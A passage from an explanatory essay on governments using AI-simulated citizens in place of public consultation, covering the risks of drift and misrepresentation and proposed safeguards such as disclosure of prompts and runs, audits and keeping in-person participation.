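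Critics can also say that real consultations rarely live up to the ideal. The OECD notes that governments sometimes hold them only to comply with the law. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. If a ministry has already decided, the people who reply gain little influence and may learn mainly not to bother again. An openly labelled simulation might be more honest than such a consultation. Still, after even a token consultation, thousands of people know that they objected, and the better remedy is to consult before deciding.

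Stromer-Galley thinks simulated focus groups are even further removed from the public than human ones, which have never represented it well because they tend to leave out the poor and the rich and include too many educated, middle-class people. She also worries about politicians repeating the simulated results. If leaders keep saying that most people accept a rule, some people may accept it because they think everyone else does. A later survey would then seem to confirm the simulation, even if it was wrong at the start.

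People could also agree to be simulated. Maria, for example, could authorise a digital twin to reply to consultations for her, and could inspect and overrule its replies. She would still miss what she might have learned by taking part, and her consent wouldn't cover people who hadn't agreed to be simulated.

The objection is weakest for future generations, because they couldn't take part in a consultation anyway. But they also can't authorise or correct the simulation, and whoever writes its prompt largely decides what the simulated people of 2150 care about. A government could instead appoint a person to argue for future generations, and the public could question that person's reasons.

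### When cheap simulation crowds out people

Public consultation can disappear without a ministry deciding to abolish it. A ministry might run a simulation alongside a survey and find that the two agree. The next year, when money is short, it runs only the simulation. A few years later, it has no recent survey to check the simulation against and few staff who know how to run a public meeting.

Researchers writing for Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy predict that organisations will be tempted to hold fewer interviews and focus groups once they know that AI can simulate the responses. eWEEK calls it "drift" when officials come to rely on simulations because simulations are convenient. The OECD warns that officials may also accept AI output without checking it, which would make drift worse.

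People whose opinions are hard to guess are the most likely to lose out. Natalie Jackson, an American pollster, gave Silver Bulletin the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 both for Donald Trump and for expanding abortion rights. A persona described as a Trump voter could easily get the abortion vote wrong. The ministry would need to hear from such voters because their views don't follow party lines.

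Replacing surveys would eventually also damage the simulations. Electric Twin builds its models from data about real people, and any such model needs newer data when opinions change. Nate Silver, who founded Silver Bulletin, argues that cheap AI analysis makes original data more valuable. If he ran a campaign, he would spend more on reaching hard-to-find voters, since a model can't detect that people have changed their minds if nobody has asked them.

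So far, these are predictions. Neither the OECD nor the Singapore researchers report a government that cancelled a consultation because it had a simulation. The OECD also warns that some governments that avoid AI might give up on a consultation that AI could have made affordable. But its examples are tools for reaching people and summarising what they say, not for simulating them.

### Proposed safeguards

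The OECD's position is that simulated citizens may help in very specific cases, but governments shouldn't treat them as a substitute for involving citizens. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's brief, which condenses the OECD's work, has more detailed recommendations for AI in public participation generally. Under these recommendations, governments should publish where they use algorithms, how these affect the process and how citizens can object. They should keep in-person and low-tech ways of taking part, and could fund these with money saved by using AI. They should also provide a way to handle complaints and let citizens help test the systems for failures.

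Spending the savings on in-person participation would counter drift. If the ministry saved £40,000 by rehearsing with personas instead of running a pilot survey, it could spend the money on meetings in places that sent few replies. The ministry would then have a reason to use AI that didn't depend on hearing from fewer people.

eWEEK adds that communities should be able to see, contest and correct how a simulation represents them, and that developers should validate models against real population data. Correction is harder than it sounds. If the ministry publishes the answers of a simulated "religious woman, 58", a real woman of that description can say that she disagrees, but that doesn't show that the persona is wrong about most such women. The ministry would have to survey a sample of them, which brings back the validation regress.

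The deliberation scholars would require organisers to disclose the model, what they know about its training data, the prompts, the number of times they ran the simulation, and how they used the results. The number of runs matters because an official can try ten prompts and publish only the result in which the simulated public supports the rule. Recording the prompt and the number of runs beforehand would make this harder.

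Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, and his colleagues have drawn up rules for how political parties use simulated voters, which he explained to Karpas. The researchers advise against using simulated focus groups to find out how people make sense of politics. Whether a party may use them to help choose a message or a position depends on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. For example, a party may use them for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. By the same reasoning, the ministry could use personas to improve the wording of its consultation questions, but not to decide whether to adopt the rule.

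Such rules also need someone to enforce them. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Weinberg (2026) finds no established international standard or certification for AI tools in public deliberation. Public bodies often lack the staff to evaluate the tools they buy, and routinely give up or neglect their right to audit them. He is writing mainly about tools that process real people's contributions, where participants can notice if a summary misrepresents them. A fully simulated public has no participants to report such errors, so outside audits matter even more.

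Most of these safeguards are recommendations that a government can ignore, but some laws require officials to consult the public or particular groups. eWEEK says simulated publics must never replace this statutory input. Whether a simulation could satisfy such a law would depend on the law's wording and how courts interpret it. But a law that entitles people to comment on a proposal is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which they never see it.

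Where no law requires consultation, it is good practice, but officials are usually free to skip it. Simulated publics are most attractive as a stopgap in these cases, and outsiders may never learn that officials used one. The same is true for a campaign choosing its slogans or a company deciding how its chatbot should answer. A law against replacing required consultations would therefore not affect most of the uses that sellers promote. Requiring officials to disclose whenever they rely on simulated opinion would cover more cases, and would at least let people object that nobody had asked them.
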